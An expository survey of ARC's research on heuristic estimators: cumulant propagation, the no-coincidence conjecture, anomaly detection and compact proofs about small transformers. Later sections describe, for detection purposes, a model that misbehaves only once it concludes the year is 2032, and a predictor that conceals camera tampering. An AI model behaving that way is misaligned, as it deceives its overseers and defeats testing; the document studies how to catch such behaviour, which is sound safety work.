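A Monte Carlo estimate also meets the definition of a heuristic estimator's output, so Christiano and colleagues needed to explain why they wanted something else. Suppose someone runs a circuit C, which turns a string of bits into a single bit, on 1,000 random inputs and gets a 1 every time. If C gave a 1 on only 99% of inputs, the chance of getting 1,000 ones in a row would be about 1 in 23,000. The paper calls such evidence much more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because no overlooked connection could undermine it.

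But the 1,000 runs don't explain why C keeps giving a 1. They would come out the same if someone had scrambled the circuit beyond understanding while keeping the function it computes. A short proof that C always gives a 1 would have to identify the part of C's structure responsible, and would indicate which changes to the circuit would preserve the result. The authors think a heuristic argument can explain in the same way, though without a proof's certainty. If there are infinitely many twin primes, they suspect that the reason is just the estimate above, and that there may be no deeper fact to discover.

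Deductive and inductive estimates differ in the direction of the reasoning. C's definition determines its structure, which determines its outputs. A deductive estimate follows this order, while someone making an inductive estimate starts with some outputs, infers that something in the structure must be causing them, and predicts that other outputs will be similar. The difference doesn't depend on random sampling, since a program could test C on a fixed list of inputs that merely look random, and its estimate would be just as accurate and no more informative.

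Deductive and inductive estimators can give very different answers. Let S be the sum of f(x) over all 2²⁵⁶ possible values of x, with a default estimate of 0 for each term, and suppose that the first 1,000 terms examined are all 7. A deductive estimator updates only those 1,000 terms, so its estimate of S rises by 7,000. An inductive estimator extrapolates from them that f(x) is probably 7 nearly everywhere, so its estimate rises to about 7 × 2²⁵⁶. Anyone betting on S should prefer the inductive estimate. Christiano and colleagues agree that realistic reasoning needs both kinds.

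They wanted to study the deductive kind alone, partly because researchers had done much less to formalise it. The paper classes logical induction and its predecessors as inductive. The deductive kind also seemed more likely to follow a few general principles, as logical deduction does, whereas they doubted that a simple theory could cover all reasoning under uncertainty. Its main attraction for AI safety was that a deductive estimate might explain why a network behaves as it does. The SmartVault problem requires such an explanation, because a sample of correct answers fits the human simulator as well as it fits the direct translator.

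The authors could not define the distinction formally. Checking every input to C counts as deduction but explains nothing, so they suggested that a good explanation must also be short.

### Circuits

The paper turns to Boolean circuits as a simpler setting than number theory. These circuits combine bits through gates such as AND, OR and XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1). The task is to estimate the probability that a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are fair coin tosses. If that probability is tiny, a good argument can do far better than sampling. It takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², but if someone shows that the output is 1 only when 256 apparently unrelated bits are all 1, the estimate is 2⁻²⁵⁶ without any sampling. If someone then points out that two of those bits are almost always equal, the estimate doubles.

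The simplest method treats the two inputs to every gate as independent. Christiano and colleagues test it on a circuit with three input bits, in which the final gate is an XOR of two AND gates. One circuit that fits their numbers is

a = (z₁ OR z₂) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)
b = (z₂ OR z₃) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)
output = a XOR b.

Each OR gives a 1 with probability ¾ and z₁ XOR z₃ does so with probability ½, so the method gives a and b a probability of ⅜ each, which is correct. It then estimates the output as

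⅜ × ⅝ + ⅝ × ⅜ = 30/64, or about 47%.

The true probability is 2/8, or 25%, since only the inputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 produce a 1. The method goes wrong because a and b share the input z₁ XOR z₃. Whenever this shared input is 0, both a and b are 0, so they agree much more often than unrelated bits would. Both are 1 with probability ¼, rather than ⅜ × ⅜ = 9/64, the value obtained by treating them as independent. Using the correct value, the estimate becomes ⅜ + ⅜ − 2 × ¼ = ¼, which is exact.

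### Means, covariances and cumulants

Tracking such facts in general requires a rule for what to assume about the rest. The paper develops one for circuits that add and multiply real numbers, with independent inputs that each follow a standard normal distribution. These circuits are closer to neural networks, although they lack ReLUs.

Mean propagation is the counterpart of treating all gates as independent. It works through the circuit and estimates the average of each intermediate value. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, but mean propagation also takes the average of a product to be the product of the averages, which can be wrong. For example, if an input z has mean 0 and the true average of z × z is 1, mean propagation estimates that average as 0.

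Covariance propagation also records the covariance of each pair of values, which measures how far they tend to rise and fall together. The average of a product is then exact as long as the recorded numbers are:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), mean propagation multiplies the averages of the two factors, 0 and 1, and gives 0. The factors share z₂, so their covariance is 1. Covariance propagation includes this term and gives the correct average of 1.

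The next step needs a new assumption. To find the covariance of a product XY with a third value Z, one has to know how all three interact, and the covariances of pairs don't determine this. The method assumes that the three values jointly follow a bell curve, which gives

Cov(XY, Z) = Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Covariance propagation underestimates the average output of a circuit that calculates z⁶ in three multiplications. The circuit computes y = z × z, then w = y × y, then w × y. Covariance propagation correctly finds that y has mean 1 and variance 2 and that w has mean 3. It estimates the covariance of w and y as 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, so its estimate for the average output is 3 × 1 + 4 = 7, while the true average is 15.

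The missing 8 is a cumulant, a measure of how a group of values interact beyond what smaller groups explain. The first cumulant of a single value is its mean, and for a pair the cumulant is the covariance. For three values it is what remains of the average of their product after subtracting everything that means and covariances account for:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

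With y in all three places, this is 15 − 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 8. Cumulants of larger groups are defined in the same way, so that the average of any product is the sum, over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, of the product of the groups' cumulants. If a group splits into two independent parts, its cumulant is 0. This suggests a broader form of the presumption of independence, which is to take a group's cumulant to be 0 until someone notices an interaction. For a pair, this is the original rule E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], and for three values it is equivalent to the bell-curve assumption.

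Cumulant propagation applies this default throughout a circuit. An argument π lists the groups of values whose cumulants the program should track, and the program sets all other cumulants to 0. It combines several arguments by merging their lists. A circuit with 1,000 gates has about 500,000 pairs of values and 166 million groups of three, so a short list of the important interactions can save a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues reported that tracking more cumulants kept improving their estimates, but they did not publish the experiments. A later ARC method for wide networks uses the same idea.

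### A square with a negative average

By the authors' own account, cumulant propagation has five of the six properties and lacks respect for proofs. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the argument tells the program to track the covariance of X and Y and that of Y and Z, both of which are 0.9, but doesn't mention X and Z. The program assumes that their covariance is 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

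1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2.

The average of a square can't be negative. The mistake is to treat X and Z as unrelated when both follow Y closely. A better default would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the covariance they would have if Y were the only link between them. The last term is then 1.62 instead of 0, and the estimate becomes 0.42. This choice has the maximum entropy, meaning that it adds the least information to what the program already has. Hutter and colleagues used the same principle to choose among coherent beliefs.

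For covariances, the program can also avoid the problem by tracking every pair, which makes it slower but still practical. Neither remedy extends to larger groups. One of the paper's examples has a single variable with mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100. Setting its sixth cumulant to 0 makes the average of a certain square less than −8,000, which is impossible, and no maximum-entropy distribution exists in this case. In other cases one exists, but nobody knows how to calculate or approximate its answer in a reasonable time.

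Christiano and colleagues rejected the easy fix of replacing every negative estimate of a square with 0, because it discards what the program has computed. An estimate of exactly 0 implies that the interactions the program left out cancel those it tracked, which there is no reason to expect. A simple version of the fix would also break the rule that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates. The researchers believed that a better algorithm probably exists and made finding one their research priority. They wrote that if nothing better than 0 were possible even in simple cases, it would cast doubt on some of the intuitions behind the project.

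## Coherence conditions and the no-coincidence conjecture, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 ARC looked for outside help with the problem of negative squares. In *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, it posed two questions about partly known tables of covariances and offered $5,000 for a solution to either.

The known entries of such a table limit what the missing ones can be. In the earlier example, where X and Z both follow Y closely, a covariance of 0 between X and Z made the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² negative. Any value from 0.62 to 1 avoids this problem for every weighted sum of the three.

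ARC asked for a fast way to tell whether a large table has any valid completion. It also asked for a fast way to find one when the known covariances are entries of AAᵀ, a known matrix A multiplied by its transpose. AAᵀ itself is then a valid completion, but it takes a long time to calculate. If A has 10,000 rows and columns, calculating 100,000 entries of AAᵀ takes about a billion multiplications, and calculating all of them takes about 500 billion. ARC wanted to find a valid completion in roughly the time it takes to calculate the known entries.

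Nobody solved either problem in full. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three awards of $500 for partial progress and concluded that the problems were hard and probably had no simple solution. Part of the difficulty was that ARC wanted the running time to grow only with the logarithm of the precision. It would accept slightly negative squares, but reducing the error from one in a thousand to one in a million should only roughly double the running time. Angell (2024), in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, gave solutions whose running time grows polynomially with the precision, so the same reduction in error could increase it a thousandfold.

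Eric Neyman had meanwhile proved a related limit. Given only a proof that f(x) is never negative, no fast estimator that meets ARC's other conditions can guarantee a non-negative estimate for every x, unless P = PP. If P = PP, a fast program could always tell whether most inputs to a circuit produce a 1, which complexity theorists widely doubt.

ARC therefore relaxed its requirement. An estimator may imply a negative value for the square of a weighted sum that nobody has examined, as long as it corrects the estimate when it receives a proof about that sum. For example, it could leave the covariance of X and Z at 0 until it received a proof about X − 2Y + Z.

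### Errors that an estimator can't predict

The conditions that remained were too weak to identify a good estimator. For Boolean circuits, Neyman had found a method whose estimates add up correctly and respect proofs, but an uninformative argument can still change its estimates. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a further condition in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, starting from the informal principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

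Their main example is Y, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is calculated, a sensible estimate is 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are calculated, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

Before the first calculation, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90 on average. If it expected 92, it should already have moved to 92. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The condition, which the paper calls iterated estimation, is

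G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

Probability theory has a law of the same form for ordinary averages, and a logical inductor's trust in its future beliefs is similar.

Iterated estimation doesn't catch every predictable error. For example, an estimator of the sum of twenty digits might see the first digit and multiply it by 20 to get its new estimate. The digit is 4.5 on average, so the expected new estimate is 90, as the condition requires. But if the digit is 9, the new estimate is 180, when 94.5 would be sensible, and if it is 0, the new estimate is 0 instead of 85.5. Anyone who knows the digit can tell which way the estimate is wrong.

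Christiano and colleagues rule this out with a condition called error orthogonality. For any other quantity X, and any subsets Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The second is an estimate of X that uses only arguments already used to estimate Y. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the second to the estimate of Y would improve that estimate. If X is the first digit, the left side is about −157 for the extrapolating estimator, as judged before anyone has calculated the digit.

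Both conditions are hard to use because they concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by having G recognise expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and return G(Y | Π′), but this would not show how G handles other expressions. The conditions are also little help in designing G, since even the simplest equation that follows from them contains G's own code. Christiano and colleagues left open whether the conditions rule out any bad estimators that the older conditions allow.

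### Accuracy and its failures

Their alternative was to judge the errors from outside. Suppose Y is drawn at random from some collection of similar expressions, f(Y) is an efficient estimate of it, and X is some number that is easy to calculate from the expression. The estimate is X-accurate if

E[ (Y − f(Y)) · X ] = 0,

where E is an average over the collection. With X = 1, this means that f is right on average. With X = f(Y), it means that multiplying f by a constant can't improve it, which the paper calls self-accuracy.

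For example, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent standard normal variables. The estimate 3b is right on average and self-accurate. It isn't a-accurate, because its error is 2a and the average of 2a × a is 2. Adding 2a makes the estimate exact. The condition has the same form as Kosoy's test for patterns in an estimator's errors, although Christiano and colleagues took the related term "multiaccuracy" from research on algorithmic fairness.

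Accuracy also suggests a way to combine arguments. If several arguments each lead to an estimate of Y, linear regression finds the weighted sum of these estimates with the smallest average squared error, though the weights are difficult to find. This sum is accurate with respect to each of the original estimates and to itself.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on the average product of n variables that have mean 0 and jointly follow a bell curve. For four variables, the answer has one term for each way of dividing them into pairs:

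Cov(Z₁, Z₂)Cov(Z₃, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₃)Cov(Z₂, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₄)Cov(Z₂, Z₃).

For 40 variables there are about 3 × 10²³ terms, too many to add one by one, but an argument can still cover many of them at once. For example, dividing the variables into ten groups of four and multiplying the ten three-term sums covers 3¹⁰ = 59,049 terms with very little work.

Suppose there are four variables, and the three covariances to be added are 3, 2 and 2. One argument adds the first two and gets 5, and another adds the last two and gets 4. Adding these estimates gives 9 instead of the true total of 7, because it counts the middle term twice. If the covariances are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, regression gives each estimate a weight of ⅔, for a total of 6. The weight depends on how much the two arguments overlap, and would be 1 if they had no term in common.

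Regression therefore requires counting the terms that two arguments share. Christiano and colleagues proved that this is as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. They build one set of pairings from a choice of "true" or "false" for every variable in the formula, and another from the seven ways to satisfy each three-part clause. The pairings in both sets correspond exactly to the assignments that make the whole formula true. So regression cannot be fast unless many other hard problems are easy too. They also conjecture that no other fast method can combine such estimates accurately.

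A program can approximate the overlap by picking random terms from one argument and checking whether the other includes them. But if two arguments cover exponentially many terms and differ in only one, this may take exponentially many checks. The authors knew of a way around this but believed it would sacrifice self-accuracy.

The permanent of a matrix caused a different problem. To calculate it, one multiplies together n entries with one from each row and one from each column, then adds up the products for every such choice. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Three quick estimates ignore some or all of the rules about which entries can go together:

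| Estimate | Rule it keeps | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row sum | One entry from each row | ½ × 3 × 7 | 10.5 |
| Column sum | One entry from each column | ½ × 4 × 6 | 12 |
| Matrix sum | Neither | ⅛ × 10² | 12.5 |

The natural way to combine them is to start from the matrix sum and correct it once for each rule, which gives 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08. This has the same form as ARC's 2022 estimate for tours between towns.

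Regression combines the row-sum, column-sum and matrix-sum estimates differently and can give an impossible result. For example, a 3×3 matrix with a 9 in one corner and 0 everywhere else has a permanent of 0. The row-sum and column-sum estimates are also 0, but the matrix-sum estimate is 6. Regression over matrices with standard normal entries gives the matrix-sum estimate a weight of about −0.3, so the combined estimate is about −1.8, although a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. The multiplicative estimate correctly gives 0.

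But the multiplicative estimate isn't accurate in the technical sense over any natural collection of matrices that the authors know of. It is also undefined when the matrix sum is 0 and the other two are not. One could perhaps restore accuracy by giving every matrix without negative entries the same estimate, but that would ignore the arguments about those matrices.

Christiano and colleagues thought the most serious objection was that someone has to choose the collection. Estimating the sum of the sixth digits of twenty particular square roots doesn't involve a given distribution of similar sums, and the estimate of 90 doesn't depend on one. They rejected accuracy as a substitute for the original conditions and had no other substitute to propose. They still thought that a good estimator, if one exists, should satisfy some formal version of the principle.

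### Outrageous coincidences

A heuristic estimator is only as good as the arguments it receives, so ARC's programme also depends on whether good arguments exist. Neyman turned this into a mathematical conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). He started from a paper by the mathematician Timothy Gowers on why people confidently believe statements that nobody has proved.

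Nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π, but Gowers explains why we would expect it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, that would be an outrageous coincidence unless there were a reason, and there is no sign of one. The general principle is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, though the reason need not be a proof. For example, when primes are counted up to a given limit, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Below 100, there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but when Neyman wrote, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

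Some coincidences happen by chance because there are so many places to look. Hilton, one of Neyman's colleagues at ARC, suggested judging coincidences by the length of their description. About 1,000 possible coincidences take 10 bits to specify. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur by chance alone. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more frequent than this.

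Neyman's conjecture is about circuits, where such chances are easier to calculate. A reversible circuit turns a string of bits into a string of the same length, and every output comes from exactly one input. A reversible circuit C on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is roughly

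(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, about 1,024 of the million or so inputs should produce such an output, and the chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still have property P for obvious reasons. For example, if C flips every bit, any input that ends in zeros produces an output that ends in ones.

The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some explanation of this kind. More precisely, there is a program V that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, and behaves as follows:

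- If C has property P, there is some π, of length at most polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

V would check heuristic arguments about P, much as a proof checker checks proofs. The conjecture doesn't require π to describe the structure of C in a natural way, although ARC hopes for a verifier that uses such descriptions.

Neyman rejected simpler versions. In one, the circuits were ordinary ones with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. But many random circuits of this kind give the same output for every input, so this would not be an outrageous coincidence. V could also check such circuits without advice by trying a few random inputs. With reversible circuits and a large n, random inputs are almost useless, because outputs that end in n zeros are too rare to turn up whether or not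 C has property P.

### Why 99%

If the figure were 100%, V would accept only circuits that have property P, and π would amount to a proof. Such proofs would be powerful because they could also show that a circuit D with n input bits and one output bit never outputs 1. From any such D, one can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves everything unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z otherwise. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P if and only if D never outputs 1.

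If every circuit with property P had a short proof that it has P, then every circuit that never outputs 1 would therefore have a short proof that it never does. That would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Neyman notes that the 100% version of the conjecture is equivalent to NP = coNP and regards the 99% version as a much weaker claim.

V can make mistakes on the remaining 1%. Suppose a circuit passes the first n bits through unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing the n zeros, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has P. The only visible reason to accept them is the unchanged first block, which the 63% without P also have, so V will probably accept those too. This is harmless as long as such circuits are rare among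 random ones.

The exact figure may not matter much. According to *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily strong versions, given one plausible extra assumption.

### A version for neural networks

Random reversible circuits have little in common with the networks ARC wants to understand. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks to use instead. They needed networks with random weights whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a striking pattern might not be a coincidence.

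Whether a very wide network has this property depends on the function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that the outputs become nearly independent as layers are added exactly when this function is nonlinear and its average over a standard bell curve is 0. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, but subtracting this constant from ReLU makes the average 0. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric about 0, meets the condition without any change.

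If the values of two inputs at some layer have a correlation of 0.5, ReLU raises the correlation to about 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 at the next three layers. It keeps rising towards 1, so a deep network treats nearly all inputs alike. With the shifted ReLU, the correlation falls to about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 and continues towards 0.

Dunbar and Aaronson then restated the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a number of layers proportional to log n. Their property P is that no input of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. As before, V must accept every network with property P, given the right advice, and reject 99% of random networks whatever the advice.

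As written, this property doesn't seem to be rare. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving n negative outputs, so on average one input does. If the outputs behave independently, no input does in about 37% of random networks. These networks all have property P, so V can't accept them all while rejecting 99% of random networks. Requiring only the first half of the outputs to be negative would be a simple fix. On average 2^(n/2) inputs should then qualify, and a network with none would again be an outrageous coincidence.

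Even after this repair, the outputs would be less independent than those of reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson's result allows a dependence between outputs that shrinks only polynomially with the network's width, and they note that making this dependence exponentially small may require exponentially wide networks. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### What would settle the conjecture

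As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted Neyman's conjecture. The results in complexity theory that autumn don't seem to have changed this. Even an algorithm that solves satisfiability problems in less than exponential time would not provide V, which has to run in polynomial time. On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a different ARC conjecture, about estimators that strictly outperform random sampling.

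The quickest way to refute Neyman's conjecture would be to show that more than 1% of random reversible circuits have property P. Hilton thinks this is very unlikely, but has said that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if it were true, because P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. The fault would be in the choice of example, and the general principle could still be true.

A more informative refutation would show that every fast verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits also fails to accept some circuit with property P. Neyman has pointed out that a refutation could show that such circuits exist without identifying one. This would avoid an apparent obstacle, since a proof that a particular circuit has the property would itself explain why. He also reports experiments in which small circuits with property P had very obvious structure, but subtler structure may require larger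 circuits.

An unconditional refutation of this kind would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, both of which are major open problems. This is because if NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short proof that it has the property, and the conjecture is true as long as property P is rare. A more realistic refutation would rest on an unproved assumption, such as the security of some form of encryption.

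Proving the conjecture looks no easier. Neyman suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof from those axioms can rule out that some circuit has property P by pure chance. ARC could still find a particular verifier that appears to work, and people could trust it as they trust a good heuristic argument.

Neyman wrote that a refutation might cause ARC to lose faith that neural networks can be explained and to change its research direction. Dunbar and Aaronson think it would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, including inside AI models. But the conjecture covers every circuit with property P, so a few extremely rare exceptions for each size of circuit could refute it, and training might never produce anything like them. If the conjecture is true, an explanation exists for each of these circuits, but the conjecture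 gives no method for finding one.

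## First applications to trained networks, 2022 to 2025

ARC began applying heuristic arguments to trained networks before the theory was settled. A heuristic explanation of a network describes some structure inside it, such as two neurons that tend to be active together, and treats everything else as unrelated. As in its 2022 paper, ARC wanted to use such explanations to estimate the probability of rare failures and to distinguish between different reasons for the same output.

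### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In late 2022, ARC proposed a way to tell such reasons apart. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond in the vault, now with several cameras. The predicted images usually all show the diamond, far more often than unrelated images would. Normally this is because the model computes every image from the diamond's predicted position, but the images also all show the diamond if the model predicts tampering with the cameras.

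Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output that arises for a different reason than it did in training. The developer collects cases where nobody has tampered with the cameras and searches for an explanation of why the images agree. For each new prediction, a program checks whether this explanation still accounts for the agreement and raises an alarm if it doesn't. No person has to understand the explanation, and the developer doesn't have to foresee how a thief might tamper with the cameras.

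An unfamiliar reason may still be harmless. For example, a new kind of lock could keep the diamond safe in a way that never came up in training. In a podcast interview, the host Filan (2023) and ARC's Mark Xu discussed how anomalies relate to bad behaviour, and the hope that a formal theory of heuristic reasoning would provide a mathematical definition of an anomaly.

Other researchers have meanwhile tried conventional statistical detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested many of them on language models that give wrong answers in particular contexts. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. This is evidence that the problem is hard, but it gives little evidence about whether ARC's approach would solve it, because these detectors did not use heuristic explanations.

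### Low probability estimation

The other application is low probability estimation. Given a network, a distribution of inputs and a formal test for bad outputs, the task is to estimate how often the network fails the test when failures are too rare for random sampling to find.

Such rare failures can matter because a company may run a model on far more inputs after release than during training, or because the inputs may change. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could show it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit, such as the name of the president. With a good method for estimating tiny probabilities, the tester could fill in those details at random. Almost none of the articles would convince the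 model, but a tiny fraction would be enough.

Hilton imagined finding three neurons that each check a different detail, where the model misbehaves only if all three are active. Suppose each is active on one input in 1,000, and nothing suggests that they are related. A million random inputs would activate each neuron about 1,000 times, but there would be only a 0.1% chance that any of those inputs activated all three at once. Someone who could see from the weights how the neurons combine would multiply the three probabilities to estimate the chance of misbehavior on a random input as 10⁻⁹.

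The developer could then train the model to lower the estimate without finding an input that causes the failure. But someone still has to define the failure formally and choose a distribution that includes such inputs.

### Proofs as an alternative

A proof would be better than an estimate if anyone could find one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that small trained networks are accurate. ARC funded the project, and Christiano advised on it.

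Gross and colleagues studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, and a mechanism called attention determines which tokens it draws information from. In this study, the tokens were whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer, to output the largest of four tokens. On average, the transformers gave the right answer for 99.92% of sequences.

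They examined the weights and worked out how the networks do this. A network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so a 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as a 47. The network then copies the number that gets the most attention.

Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with an argument that the result can't be higher than the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies:

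- The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy.
- A shorter one uses the fact that these networks can't fail on a sequence if they succeed on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, with at most three of them distinct. It takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.
- The best of the strategies that avoid checking every combination of three numbers takes about 2²¹ operations, but guarantees only 70.2%.

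The guarantee drops to 31.6% when the proof uses less computation to handle attention. The table of attention strengths is the product of several smaller matrices, and nearly all of it follows one simple pattern, with the main component about 600 times as large as the next. Multiplying the matrices out would confirm this, but takes too many operations. A shorter proof can instead simplify each matrix separately and set a limit on the resulting error. Each error is small and looks like noise, but the limit has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. In one such attempt, the limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

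Simple addition has the same problem. A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are unrelated. A proof has to use the larger figure unless it can rule out a pattern in the signs, which is often very hard. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case limits with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the proofs in 2024, goes further and calls provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC (not the Wilson Wu who later worked on wide MLPs), drafted a heuristic estimate for the same task. It roughly follows the proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy, but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. According to ARC, the result is much closer to the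 true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs. This supports the suggestion of Gross and colleagues, though this network's accuracy can also be checked by running it on every input.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the proof method to networks that learn an operation from abstract algebra, and used the guarantees to compare a new explanation of these networks with earlier ones. The more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. A person still had to write a new proof strategy for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes avoiding this manual step by building the proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to break the first one's internal values into simpler features. In tests on a language model with 33 million weights, the method gave a meaningful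 guarantee for single MLP layers but not for the whole model, because the errors were too large. Proofs have therefore not yet overcome the difficulty that Gross and colleagues identified.

### Surprise accounting

A proof has two measures of quality: its length and how close its guarantee comes to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these as measures of an explanation's simplicity and accuracy, which pull against each other. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposed measuring both in the same unit, the bit. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss, and an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. ARC's formula is

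total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. The best explanation has the lowest total.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but its output is always TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs seems equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise at getting TRUE for all of them is 256 bits.

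The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. An OR of two random bits is TRUE three times in four, so each input now contributes log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and all 256 inputs together contribute 106.25 bits. The explanation takes 1 bit to specify because the gate could have been an AND.

The NOT gates also have a pattern. At each position in the first layer, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT gate. At every later layer, the two halves match. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of positions. If the AND and OR gates are otherwise random, the two halves have a correlation of −1 at the first layer, and this correlation halves at each layer until it is −0.125 at the final gate. Both inputs to the final OR gate are then FALSE with probability (1 − 0.125)/4 instead of 1/4, so the output is TRUE with probability 0.78125. This leaves 91.17 bits of surprise,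 a reduction only slightly larger than the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern.

But it becomes much more useful when combined with another pattern, in which every AND in the top half corresponds to an OR in the bottom half, and every OR to an AND. Describing this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. Together, the two patterns imply that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, just as "not both" means the same as "at least one is not". One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, which leaves no surprise.

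| Explanation | Its cost in bits | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| With the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| With the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

There is no reason to expect a better explanation. The designer of the circuit chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its opposite, and joined them with an OR. The bottom half involved seven choices of gate and 15 choices about NOT gates, and the final OR was one more choice, for a total of 23. In general, ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, and the search for a better explanation can stop if the two match.

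The final explanation in this example is also a proof, but the method doesn't require one. Researchers can use it to judge whether a list of memorised answers explains a network's behaviour. The list may be a good explanation if the network has only memorised the answers, but if the network uses a general rule, that rule should have a lower total than the list.

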